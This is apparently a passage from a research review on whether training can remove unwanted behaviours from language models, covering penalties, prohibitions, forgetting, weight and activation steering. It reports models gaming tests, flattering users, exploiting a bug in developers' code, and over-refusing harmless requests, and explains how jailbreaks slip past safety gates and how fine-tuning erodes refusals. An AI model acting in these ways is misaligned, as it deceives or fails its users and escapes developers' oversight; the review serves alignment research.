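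When the researchers removed the penalties and kept the rewards, the number of attempts stopped growing and performance fell. Penalties helped far less on long multiplication, where the model was poor at checking its work. The researchers first had to teach it to check by fine-tuning it on another model's solutions, which included checks. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen that skill, and it produced better results.

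*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that uses no correct answers. A model writes a prompt that would make it reason badly about a particular problem, for example as a "careless reasoner". Training then penalises tokens in the model's normal solutions that this prompt would have made more likely. Three Qwen3 models gained an average of 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 percentage points across seven mathematics benchmarks. This was better than training each model to imitate a copy of itself that had seen the correct answer. Because the copy has seen the answer, it reasons too confidently, and imitating it suppresses the doubts and corrections that hard problems require.

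That is a good result for subtraction, but it took several safeguards. If a token has probability p₀ normally and p₋ under the careless prompt, the weight of its penalty is

G = max(0, p₋ − p₀).

A token that rises from 0.2 to 0.5 gets a weight of 0.3, while a comma with a probability of 0.9 either way gets none. Pei and colleagues also replaced the ordinary unlikelihood loss, which pushes hardest on the tokens with the highest probability, with a version whose push weakens as a token's probability approaches 1. Finally, they added a term that keeps the model's probabilities close to their original values. This term is additive because it specifies what the model should preserve.

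### Cheng's case for prohibitions

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, March 2026), a position paper with no new experiments, offers a general explanation of why negative signals work. Someone choosing the better of two responses has to weigh accuracy, tone, length and much else, and the importance of each depends on the others and on who is asking. Cheng argues that no finite number of comparisons can capture such a preference, so the model learns something simpler that tends to accompany it, such as agreeing with the user. This would explain why models trained on preferences flatter people.

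Cheng thinks it is easier to say what is wrong with a response than what is right with it. A response either breaks a prohibition or does not, and a person can check each prohibition separately, without considering the context or the rest of the list. The list is finite, and each new prohibition narrows the range of permitted responses without allowing anything an earlier one ruled out, so after enough of them the remaining responses should be roughly acceptable. Cheng borrows this argument from the philosopher Karl Popper, who pointed out that one counterexample refutes a general claim, while no number of confirmations can prove it.

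Some prohibitions do fit this description, such as a rule against code that doesn't compile, because whether a program compiles does not depend on who is asking. But Cheng's examples also include revealing private information and generating malware, which are less clear-cut. Giving out a home address can violate privacy if a stranger asks for it, but not if its owner wants it at the top of a letter. The same code can be malware or part of a security team's test. Developers can write either rule in one line, but deciding whether a response breaks it takes the same judgement about context that makes preferences difficult. Negative wording doesn't help by itself, since "do not be unhelpful" is no easier to check than "be helpful".

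The claim about convergence has a different problem, which is that prohibitions shrink the set of permitted responses without necessarily raising the proportion of good ones. A model that answered every request with "I can't help with that" would obey rules against malware, invented citations, private data and false statements. Which permitted response a model gives depends on its pretraining prior. Cheng accepts this and relies on pretraining to supply competent answers. The failures on Qwen3-8B-Base and on long multiplication suggest that the argument depends heavily on that assumption.

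The mathematics experiments do not support the supposed asymmetry between positive and negative signals. Zhu and colleagues used one program to judge answers right or wrong, so the positive signal was as discrete and checkable as the negative one. Penalties preserved more variety because of how they redistribute probability. Cheng also predicts that capable models will write shorter and denser responses because they have learned more about what to leave out. Tang and colleagues found that penalties alone made solutions longer and rewards alone made them shorter, although a long solution to a mathematics problem is not the same as a wordy reply.

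Cheng's conclusion is more moderate than the argument for it. Cheng assigns safety, factual accuracy and consistency to negative constraints, but concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive training. The division is sensible where violations are easy to check. The two kinds of training still overlap, because a good reply to a dangerous request has to avoid the harm and also say something useful.

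### Memorising what to avoid

In the mathematics experiments, the penalised responses were the model's own, so they contained little that it could not already produce. Text that someone else supplies may be new to the model, and to make one particular string very unlikely while leaving similar strings alone, the model has to store something about that string.

Roger (2023), in *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether this stored information could come out again. The experiment used Pythia-160M, a small model with 160 million parameters, and passwords of 16 tokens drawn from an alphabet of 26. It had three stages:

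- Fine-tuning taught the model to produce random passwords after the word "regular".
- DPO trained it to prefer random passwords to 2,560 forbidden ones, each of which appeared 60 times, until the forbidden ones had extremely low probabilities.
- Further fine-tuning trained it to output 95 per cent of the forbidden passwords after the word "reverse", while the earlier training continued.

Training never encouraged the model to output the remaining 5 per cent, or 128 passwords. Yet it guessed them 13 per cent better than chance on average over eight runs, which it should not have done if it had learned only to avoid them after "regular". The measure averages over tokens, so this appears to mean that the probability of a correct token rose from about 3.8 to about 4.3 per cent. The model was still far from reciting a password. Roger took the figure from the point in the last stage when the effect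 was largest. That choice does not explain the result, because new random passwords measured in the same way stayed slightly below chance.

The effect appeared only in some models, and only when the prompt included the two prefix words and the held-out passwords made up less than a quarter of the forbidden ones. Roger also had to freeze half of the network during the DPO stage so that the model would store the passwords where it could use them in other contexts, though the post is inconsistent about which half. Most importantly, the last stage explicitly trained the model to recite most of the forbidden list. Penalising the passwords gave the model knowledge that this additive training could later draw out, even for passwords it left out, but the penalty did not by itself make the passwords more likely.

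The penalty suppressed a behaviour while creating a capability. Roger worries that an AI system might stumble on an obscure bug in its developers' code and exploit it. If the developers penalise that exploit heavily, the system may memorise the bug. Developers therefore have reason to keep secrets out of training examples, even those with the lowest possible reward. The experiment provides much less evidence about faults such as flattery, which a model has already learned from pretraining and which involve no secret.

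### Warnings in training text

SFT on the words "do not use this code" followed by code raises the probability of both the words and the code, though a person may read the code as a negative example. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary code mixed with material about security flaws, then asked it for functions that could easily contain such flaws. Before fine-tuning, 16.7 per cent of its outputs contained vulnerable code. The rate was 83.3 per cent after training on unmarked vulnerable code, and 76.7 per cent when warnings such as "DO NOT USE" surrounded the same kind of code. Descriptions of vulnerabilities without any code raised the rate to 33.3 per cent, and training only on secure examples lowered it to 10.0 per cent.

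Every output of the model trained on warnings also contained the warning text. The model had learned to write a warning and, usually, bad code with it, as in its training examples. Enkhbayar concludes that models learn what tends to follow a context, not why it appears there. The experiment supports this conclusion for SFT, but it included no penalty, so it gives no evidence that penalties backfire.

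The figures are also rough. Every rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 outputs per condition. If so, the results with and without warnings differed by two outputs, and a test this small cannot show that warnings have no effect. But the rise from 5 vulnerable outputs to 23 is much too large to be chance. Enkhbayar, the paper's only author, submitted it as part of an application to a research training programme.

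A label may work better in the prompt than in the response, as in Ray's proposal for conditional prefixing. Anthropic's inoculation experiments put the label in the prompt, as a request for the bad behaviour rather than a warning against it. A model trained with prompts that explicitly asked for solutions that game the tests wrote correct solutions when the request was absent.

### Telling a model not to mention something

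Developers also write "do not" in the prompts of finished models, which changes no weights and often fails. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had one natural single-word answer, and forbade that word. The model still used the word in 5 per cent of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44 per cent when it was at least 0.8.

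People sometimes explain such failures by saying that naming a word makes the model more likely to produce it. Rana found some support for this, since the ban raised the word's probability in 27 per cent of failures. But it also did so in 13 per cent of successes, and in most failures the ban reduced the probability too little. The prompts also demanded exactly one word, and a model that must name the capital of France in one word other than "Paris" has no good alternative.

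The lack of an alternative matters because models seem to process negation partly by finding an alternative. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) report that recent models repeat the original answer in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. The researchers also found components inside the network that suppress "Madrid" and promote another city, such as "Paris". In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found both processes in two older models. Building a positive meaning, so that "not gas" favours liquids and solids, played a larger part than suppressing "gas".

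Training can make models much better at obeying these instructions. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) studied chatbots whose prompt tells them to avoid one topic, the "pink elephant", and discuss a related one instead. A chatbot that advises on British universities might have to avoid American ones. The researchers used a language model to generate 162,000 conversations that ended with the chatbot mentioning the forbidden topic. The same model then rewrote the last reply to remove the topic and steer back to the permitted one. The researchers trained on these pairs with DPO, using the rewritten reply as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one.

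Before this training, a model with 13 billion parameters mentioned the unwanted topic in 34 per cent of test conversations, whether or not the prompt forbade it. Afterwards, it did so in 15 per cent when the prompt forbade the topic, close to GPT-4's 13 per cent. Without the instruction, the rate remained 34 per cent, so the model had learned to follow the ban and could still discuss the topics. The pairs of topics in the test did not occur in training, so the skill carried over to new bans of the same kind. Castricato and colleagues did not test bans on a whole category or on several topics at once.

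Every training pair showed what to avoid and what to say instead. This fits the idea that avoidance works best with a replacement, but the researchers didn't train a version without one, so the experiment doesn't show how much the replacement contributed. Their method simplifies Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own responses according to written principles. Cheng cites Constitutional AI as a success for negative constraints because most of its principles are prohibitions. But developers also fine-tune the model on the rewritten responses, so much of the training signal is additive.

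A model that obeys a ban may still retain some trace of the forbidden concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe scenes such as an Arctic landscape without mentioning, for example, a white bear. The name comes from psychology experiments in which people who tried not to think of a white bear found the thought harder to avoid. The forbidden terms appeared in 10 per cent of descriptions when the model had no instruction about them and in none when they were banned. Compliance was far better than in Rana's test, probably in part because an Arctic landscape is easy to describe without mentioning bears.

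The descriptions were nevertheless slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than descriptions written without any instruction. The average difference in similarity was small, at 0.012 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021), or 0.23 standard deviations. A model told not to mention self-harm, for example, often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. The concept also remained detectable in the model's internal activations, but less strongly than when the prompt asked for it, so there was no full rebound of the kind the psychological comparison might suggest. Some trace is to be expected when the prompt mentions the concept, and a model may need to represent a concept to avoid it. The study tested only instructions, so it does not show whether a concept suppressed by training would still influence the output in this way.

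## How trained behaviours are stored: covered over or overwritten

As a claim about storage, "training can only add" assumes that the mechanism behind a behaviour stays in the weights when the model no longer uses it, and that fine-tuning adds something like a gate that controls when the mechanism runs.

The rival view is that fine-tuning changes the same weights that produced the old behaviour, rather than adding a separate gate. The old behaviour decays as training repurposes those weights, and after enough training the model would have to relearn it from scratch. Experiments support both views, sometimes at different stages of the same training run.

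### The wrapper experiments

This question is hard to study in ordinary language models because nobody knows exactly which abilities they have. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies small models built to have known abilities. In its main experiment, a model learned during pretraining to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9 per cent of the counting examples were about the letter "a" and 0.1 per cent were about "b".

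The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count "b". In much of the fine-tuning data, "b" occurred exactly once more than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one. Its accuracy at counting "a" soon collapsed, and judging by its output alone, it had lost the ability.

They looked for the old ability, counting "a"s, inside the network in two ways. First, they pruned the neurons whose removal would most improve this counting. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, meaning small training steps, pruning 5 to 15 neurons brought the old ability back and made the new one worse. Second, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity off a network's internal activations. In most versions, the probe could recover the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned model about as well as from the original.

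Finally, they trained the model to count "a" again. It reached perfect accuracy in about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that had learned to count "b" from the start needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. When the original model's pretraining had included more counting of "b", its ability to count "a" returned within 100 to 1,000 steps.

Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for the small change that fine-tuning adds. A model that computed f(x) before fine-tuning computes g(f(x)) afterwards, where f is the original ability and g is the wrapper. Here f counts the "a"s and g adds one. The fine-tuned model still has to count "a"s to produce its new answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether machinery persists when a model has no use for it.

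In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on simple children's stories, some of which had a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them not to write twists. They then retrained these models on stories with twists, and gave the same training to a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist for the only fine-tuning recipe that reduced twists to the control's level.

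| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| No twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

In this relearning test, the suppressed models relearned faster than the control. The percentages are rough, because nearly all the published figures are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 stories per measurement. The gap after 30 steps may be nine stories against five. The training loss is firmer evidence, because in the suppressed models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

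These results come from fine-tuning with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining. At the higher of these rates, the probe sometimes found less of the old ability. In another set of models, whose weights the researchers set with a program, fine-tuning changed the underlying computation only when the learning rate was high enough and counting "a" no longer helped with counting "b".

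The fine-tuning in these experiments was also additive, with no penalty on the old output, so the wrappers are not a reason to prefer positive examples to penalties.

### A gate for unsafe requests

Samyak Jain, who led that work, also led *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), which studied what safety training changes inside a model. The researchers trained small models on artificial tasks in which each request combined an operation with an object. Whether a request was unsafe depended on the combination, just as "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. They then trained the models to refuse unsafe combinations, using SFT, DPO or an unlearning method that rewards the refusal and penalises the unsafe answer.

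They then examined how this training changed individual layers. If W is a layer's original weight matrix and ΔW is the change, the layer's response to an input x becomes

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx.

Any change to a matrix can be written as W + ΔW, so the evidence comes from how ΔW affected different requests. ΔWx was close to zero for safe requests and much larger for unsafe ones. It also pointed mostly in directions that W hardly produces, so the unsafe requests formed a separate cluster in the network's activations. Successful jailbreaks produced activations similar to those of safe requests. ΔW then had little effect, and the model carried out the task as it would have before safety training.

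That is close to a literal gate. In this setting, DPO and unlearning, which both penalise the unsafe answer, separated the two kinds of request more sharply than SFT did and made jailbreaks harder to construct. However, one type of jailbreak still succeeded 97 per cent of the time against a model trained with DPO.

The researchers found similar clusters when they compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions. This extends the result to real language models, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because chat models also learn to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

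Other work on large models suggests that fine-tuning can hide abilities. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarises a study by Kotha and colleagues, who concluded that fine-tuning skews a model's inference about which task it faces but leaves the ability in place. *TuCo* (2025) describes experiments in which translating prompts into languages with little training data brought back the ability to learn from examples in the prompt and made harmful answers more likely.

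### Shared weights and forgetting

One explanation for why training might only add gates is that stored features overlap. Removing one feature would damage those that overlap with it, so training that has to keep the model useful might add a small correction on top instead. *The Geometry of Alignment* also appeals to this overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, traces the idea of distributed storage to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others, which described concepts as patterns across many units.

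Trying to remove an ability from a model does more damage for some abilities than for others. *SCALPEL* (2026) reports attempts to remove 24 abilities from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct through small edits to its weights. One edit lowered translation accuracy from 82.5 to 57.5 per cent and left the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, at about 11. Another lowered accuracy on a language generation task from 100 to 77.8 per cent but raised perplexity to 51. Neither ability disappeared. According to the paper, the damage was greater for generation because it relies on broad, shared circuitry.

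Training that adds a behaviour also changes shared weights, so it can overwrite an old behaviour by accident. Researchers have known since the late 1980s that neural networks can abruptly lose old abilities when they learn new tasks. This effect, called catastrophic forgetting, is the standard counterexample to the claim that training never removes behaviours.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a model with two million parameters to add numbers, then reverse digits, then sort them, and then add modulo 1,000. As the model learned each task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. The forgetting stopped when the researchers mixed in examples of the old tasks that the model itself had generated before each new stage.

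Accuracy measures only output, so a gate could explain this too. Another of their experiments is harder to explain with a gate. A language model can store roughly two to four bits of information per parameter, and the researchers brought a six-million-parameter model close to that limit by training it on 17,000 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned it on Spanish, adding a term to the loss that penalised changes to its predictions on text it had generated beforehand. At every strength they tried for this term, the model improved at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English.

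If training had only suppressed the model's English, the extra term should have kept it accessible. The model more likely lacked the capacity for both and overwrote some of what it knew. Some companies train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so this could happen outside the laboratory. But developers can't rely on overwriting to remove an unwanted behaviour, because it isn't selective.

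Evidence on how forgetting changes with model size is mixed. Marek and colleagues found that, among models with equally good pretraining, larger ones forgot less. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* cites an earlier study by Yun Luo and colleagues in which forgetting grew with size.

### Hidden first, lost later

A trained behaviour may be covered over at one time and overwritten at another. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on an artificial grammar in which every symbol had several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. In the main experiment, each symbol had six expansions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on text that used only three, with no penalty for using the other three.

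The model used the dropped expansions half the time at first, but soon almost stopped. It could still interpret them, however: when they appeared earlier in a sequence, it predicted what came next almost as well as possible. Its internal representation of a dropped expansion also remained nearly identical to that of a retained synonym. This predictive ability and the similarity between representations faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

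The researchers attribute the difference to two kinds of movement in the weights. A consistent push moves a weight a distance proportional to ηt, where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. Random noise partly cancels itself out, so it moves a weight only in proportion to η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore

t ∝ 1/η for a consistent push, and t ∝ 1/η² for noise.

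If a consistent push suppresses the behaviour and noise erodes the machinery behind it, then at a tenth of the learning rate, suppression should take ten times as many steps and erosion a hundred times as many. Experiments at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten matched these predictions. This may also be why Jain and colleagues found abilities so well preserved after fine-tuning at low learning rates.

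Luo and colleagues then changed the loss function so that it stopped lowering a token's probability once the token was sufficiently unlikely. The representations eroded on the same schedule. So in these models, continuing to train against a behaviour after it has vanished from the output does not help to remove it. Weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero, sped up the erosion when it was strong enough. Pulling the weights back towards their original values delayed or prevented the erosion.

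They found a similar pattern in an eight-layer model that they pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The fine-tuning first hid the model's ability to write French and then largely destroyed it. Well before 100 steps, the model had almost stopped writing French, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after that point. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers reintroduced it before the deterioration, but relearned it much less readily if they waited until later.

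The evidence is weaker for models that people use. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder to prefer particular code formatting, and found the two stages only in some cases.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, facts about invented people, such as where they worked and which city they came from. The model's recall of facts it already knew collapsed when it had learned almost none of the new ones. Recall of the old facts then recovered as the model learned the new ones, and only later declined slowly. The old facts never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so they must have survived the collapse.

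Palit and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Questions about different facts have much in common, so early training moves the representations of all of them in the same direction, towards the new answers. This hides the old facts but largely preserves the differences between them. Once each new fact has been learned individually, the common shift interferes with the new answers, and training reverses it. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the lasting loss.

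When the new facts concerned real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts kept declining instead of recovering, probably because a product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful. Yet most of the old facts came back when the researchers removed the single largest direction of change from each weight matrix, which suggests that those facts had not been erased. Removing a random direction had no effect.

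Grammar rules, languages and facts are all capabilities, and none of this training was meant to remove an unwanted behaviour, so a tendency such as flattering users may not go through the same two stages. It may be easier to overwrite if it depends on only a few weights, or harder if the model keeps using the same mechanism to be polite.

### Why safety training wears off before general knowledge

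Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals while leaving its grammar and general knowledge mostly intact. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the amount of data behind each. It treats a model as a compressed record of all its training data and derives that adding a small new dataset worsens the record of each earlier dataset roughly in inverse proportion to that earlier dataset's size. If the pretraining data were a thousand times larger than the safety data, the record of the safety data would worsen about a thousand times more. The paper compares this to springs joined end to end, where the weakest stretches furthest, and calls the effect elasticity.

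The derivation assumes that the model fits all the datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, which usually favours the most recent. The theory therefore leaves out much of what causes forgetting.

Their experiments are more informative. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and were less safe than the others by the time the decline levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in versions of one model that had seen more pretraining data.

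Ji and colleagues interpret this as a pull back towards pretraining. Ordinary gradient updates could produce some of it without any such pull, because a very safe model assigns low probability to unsafe answers and so receives larger updates from them. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) fits the gradient explanation, since it links the reversion mainly to examples that the aligned model predicts badly. That explanation accounts for the faster fall, but not for why the safer models ended up worse.

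How widely a behaviour is used probably matters too. Almost any new training text exercises grammar and common knowledge, much as the repeated examples did for Marek and colleagues' model. Few datasets contain dangerous requests with refusals, so usually nothing maintains the refusals as the weights change. Safety training also tends to make shallower changes than pretraining. An adjustment that acts on a narrow set of inputs may take only a small change to undo, while pretraining builds general abilities over a very large number of steps, and many other abilities come to depend on them. Pretraining involves more repetition, more varied use and deeper changes, so it is hard to tell which of these explanations matters most.

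Safety training trains a model to refuse, and fine-tuning makes the refusals disappear. This is awkward for the view that training never subtracts, because that view implies that the refusals are still in the model too, hidden beneath the newer training.

### A fault that seemed to need no new machinery

An exploratory analysis from 2026 found some evidence for this in model organisms based on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to give bad medical advice. Its method comes from research on function vectors, which copies activations from one prompt to another to find the parts of a network that carry a task. The analysis instead ran a clean model and its faulty version on the same question and copied activations from the clean one into the faulty one.

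In the Qwen model, copying the output of 17 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, was enough to make most answers safe. The search had considered 1,008 parts of the network. A language model rated answers to 36 new questions without being told which version had produced them. It rated 27 of the altered model's answers as safe, compared with 3 from the faulty model and 30 from the clean one. In the Llama model, the same approach raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean version.

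The parts that fine-tuning had changed most were not the ones that mattered for the fault, and a search for features specific to the faulty Qwen model found none. Adding the average difference between the faulty and clean models' activations to the clean model also largely failed to create the fault. It lowered the number of safe answers from 14 to 9 out of 15, but a random change of the same size lowered it to 12. The tentative conclusion was that fine-tuning had rearranged mechanisms the model already had, so there would be nothing new to remove.

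The samples were small, each model was trained only once, and the design favoured this result. Fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the network and keeps the original weights frozen, so it could not have overwritten the old mechanism. Copying activations from the clean model also supplies part of the safe answer, so its success does not show that the faulty model could still have produced that answer itself.

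### Telling hidden from gone

A probe can show that information about an old behaviour is present in a model, but not that the model uses it, and Barez and colleagues urge caution in interpreting such findings. For instance, the number of "a"s in a string is determined by the string, so a network's activations may carry that number even if the network no longer counts. A linear probe can also miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. Luo and colleagues' test with dropped expansions in the context is more convincing, because the model's predictions depended on interpreting them.

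Pruning tests whether a particular part of the network suppresses a behaviour. If removing that part restores the behaviour, most of the machinery for it must already have been there. But researchers choose what to prune by searching for whatever improves the old behaviour, which is itself a mild form of training. Choosing 5 to 15 neurons can hardly create an ability to count, but a search that may delete thousands could create substantial new abilities. If pruning fails to restore the behaviour, it may still be there, suppressed by a mechanism spread across the network.

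Relearning speed is the measure closest to the definition of removal, but it needs a control model that never learned the behaviour, and for a large model that could require a second pretraining run. Without the control, researchers might mistake the effect of related abilities for remnants of the old behaviour when a model relearns quickly. Slow relearning can also mislead, because a damaged model may learn everything slowly. Researchers would therefore want to check that the model learns unrelated tasks at a normal rate.

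## Subtracting a behaviour's direction from weights or activations

If developers knew which part of a network produced an unwanted behaviour, they could try to subtract that part instead of training against the behaviour. A behaviour may correspond to a direction in the model's weights, which stay fixed after training, or in its activations, the numbers the network computes for each token. It rarely has its own dedicated neurons. Researchers have tried subtracting directions from both weights and activations, which often reduces the behaviour substantially but seldom eliminates it.

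### Subtracting a fine-tune

To subtract a behaviour from the weights, developers first train a copy of the model to show more of it. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the resulting change in weights a task vector. They then subtract a multiple of it from the original model:

w′ = w − a(w_bad − w)

Here w is the original weights, w_bad is the weights of the misbehaving copy, and a is the strength of the edit, which the researchers tune on separate data. The method assumes that if moving the weights one way makes a behaviour more common, moving them the opposite way makes it rarer. This holds for very small changes, where a network's output varies almost linearly with its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights much more, so only experiments can show whether the assumption still holds.

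In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic online comments until 57 per cent of its outputs were toxic. They then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights and compared the result with other methods.

| Method | Toxic outputs (%) | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
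| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0 | over 10 billion |

Subtraction did better than fine-tuning on good examples on both measures. It also avoided the damage caused by gradient ascent, probably because gradient ascent makes larger updates as a text becomes less likely, while the ordinary training that produces the toxic copy levels off. GPT-2 had learned its toxicity in pretraining, so nobody had deliberately introduced the fault being removed.

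The result did not carry over easily to a larger model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction could not make Llama-2-7B less toxic without harming its reasoning and general knowledge. A model fine-tuned on toxic comments also learns things unrelated to toxicity, such as how to write a comment, and subtracting the whole weight change removes those too. Subtraction worked once the researchers took out the components that this weight change shared with those from seven unrelated fine-tunes. This was their own refinement, so they had some incentive to show the plain method's weaknesses.

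### Cancelling what two fine-tunes share

Contrastive weight steering deals with the same problem by using two small fine-tunes, one that induces the desired behaviour and one that induces its opposite. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, takes the difference between them as the behaviour's direction:

w′ = w + k(w₊ − w₋)

Suppose both fine-tunes start from weights w and change them by s, because they use similar prompts and a similar style, but one also adds b for the behaviour and the other subtracts it. Then w₊ = w + s + b and w₋ = w + s − b, so the shared change cancels when we subtract one from the other, leaving 2b. Subtracting only the bad fine-tune's weight change would also subtract s. Real pairs of fine-tunes are not exactly symmetrical, so some of the shared change will usually remain.

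The paper used this method to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On prompts unlike the training data, the method could often change behaviour more than activation steering could before general capabilities declined. How much capability the model loses therefore depends on the strength of the edit. The method also partly reversed the sycophancy and loss of refusals caused by fine-tuning on an unrelated task, while preserving the gains on that task. The paper showed that adding a direction could induce misalignment, but this is weaker evidence that subtracting one would remove it.

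In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to make models refuse more harmful requests, using a version of contrastive steering that edits only some of the weight matrices. On requests about crime, the edit raised the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 42.2 to 86.0 per cent, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.2 to 15.4 per cent. When they limited the edit to a small set of components they had linked to refusal, which is their own method, the model refused 83.6 per cent of the crime requests and 2.6 per cent of the harmless ones. The difference between the two edits was not always so large. When the broader edit targeted hateful requests, the model refused 0.8 per cent of harmless ones.

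### Subtracting a trait while the model runs

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) finds directions for character traits in a model's activations. A program takes a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and writes prompts that elicit it and prompts that elicit its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

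Adding v to the activations as the model generates text strengthens the trait, which shows that the direction affects behaviour. Subtracting v changes each activation h to h − av and weakens the trait. Anthropic used this subtraction to reverse unwanted traits that models had acquired in fine-tuning, but it also made the models less capable. One likely reason is that it shifts the activations at every token by the same amount, including tokens unrelated to the trait.

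Chen and Arditi (2025) measured this side effect in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, which raised its accuracy on those facts from 6 to 93 per cent but also made it hallucinate more. Subtracting the hallucination vector at run time returned hallucination to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37 per cent. The vector evidently overlapped with something the model needed in order to recall the new facts.

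### Adding a trait to keep it out

Preventative steering, the alternative that gives the follow-up its title, adds the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. In the same experiment, this also returned invention to its original level, and the model kept 79 per cent accuracy on the new facts. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed.

A simplified calculation shows why adding a trait can keep a model from learning it. Let b be the strength of the trait before fine-tuning, t the strength that best fits the training data, and s the amount developers add. Training only has to supply the rest, t − b − s. Once the developers take the vector away, the trait has strength

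b + (t − b − s) = t − s.

If b is 1 and t is 5, ordinary fine-tuning leaves the trait at 5, while adding 4 during training leaves it at 1. Subtracting 2 during training would leave it at 7, because the model would learn to compensate.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports such an increase in emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, here bad medical advice. Steering away from the misalignment direction during training raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24 to 50 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter model and from about 19 to 28 per cent in a 32-billion-parameter one. Random vectors of matching size caused no such rise. Subtracting a direction during training can thus have the opposite effect to subtracting it afterwards.

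Preventative steering has limits too. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that induced hallucination or sycophancy. Even at the strongest steering setting, hallucination stayed at 70 per cent or more in all three. They steered only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may explain the weaker effect. Steering also changed behaviour it was not meant to affect. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the hallucination vector cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent. On another benchmark, sycophancy steering made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model comply with more unsafe requests. None of these changes showed up in MMLU scores. Each result comes from a single run, but the large drop in harmful compliance appeared in all three models.

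### Deleting a direction during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a direction throughout training instead of adding it. If v has length 1, the method replaces each activation h with

h − (h · v)v,

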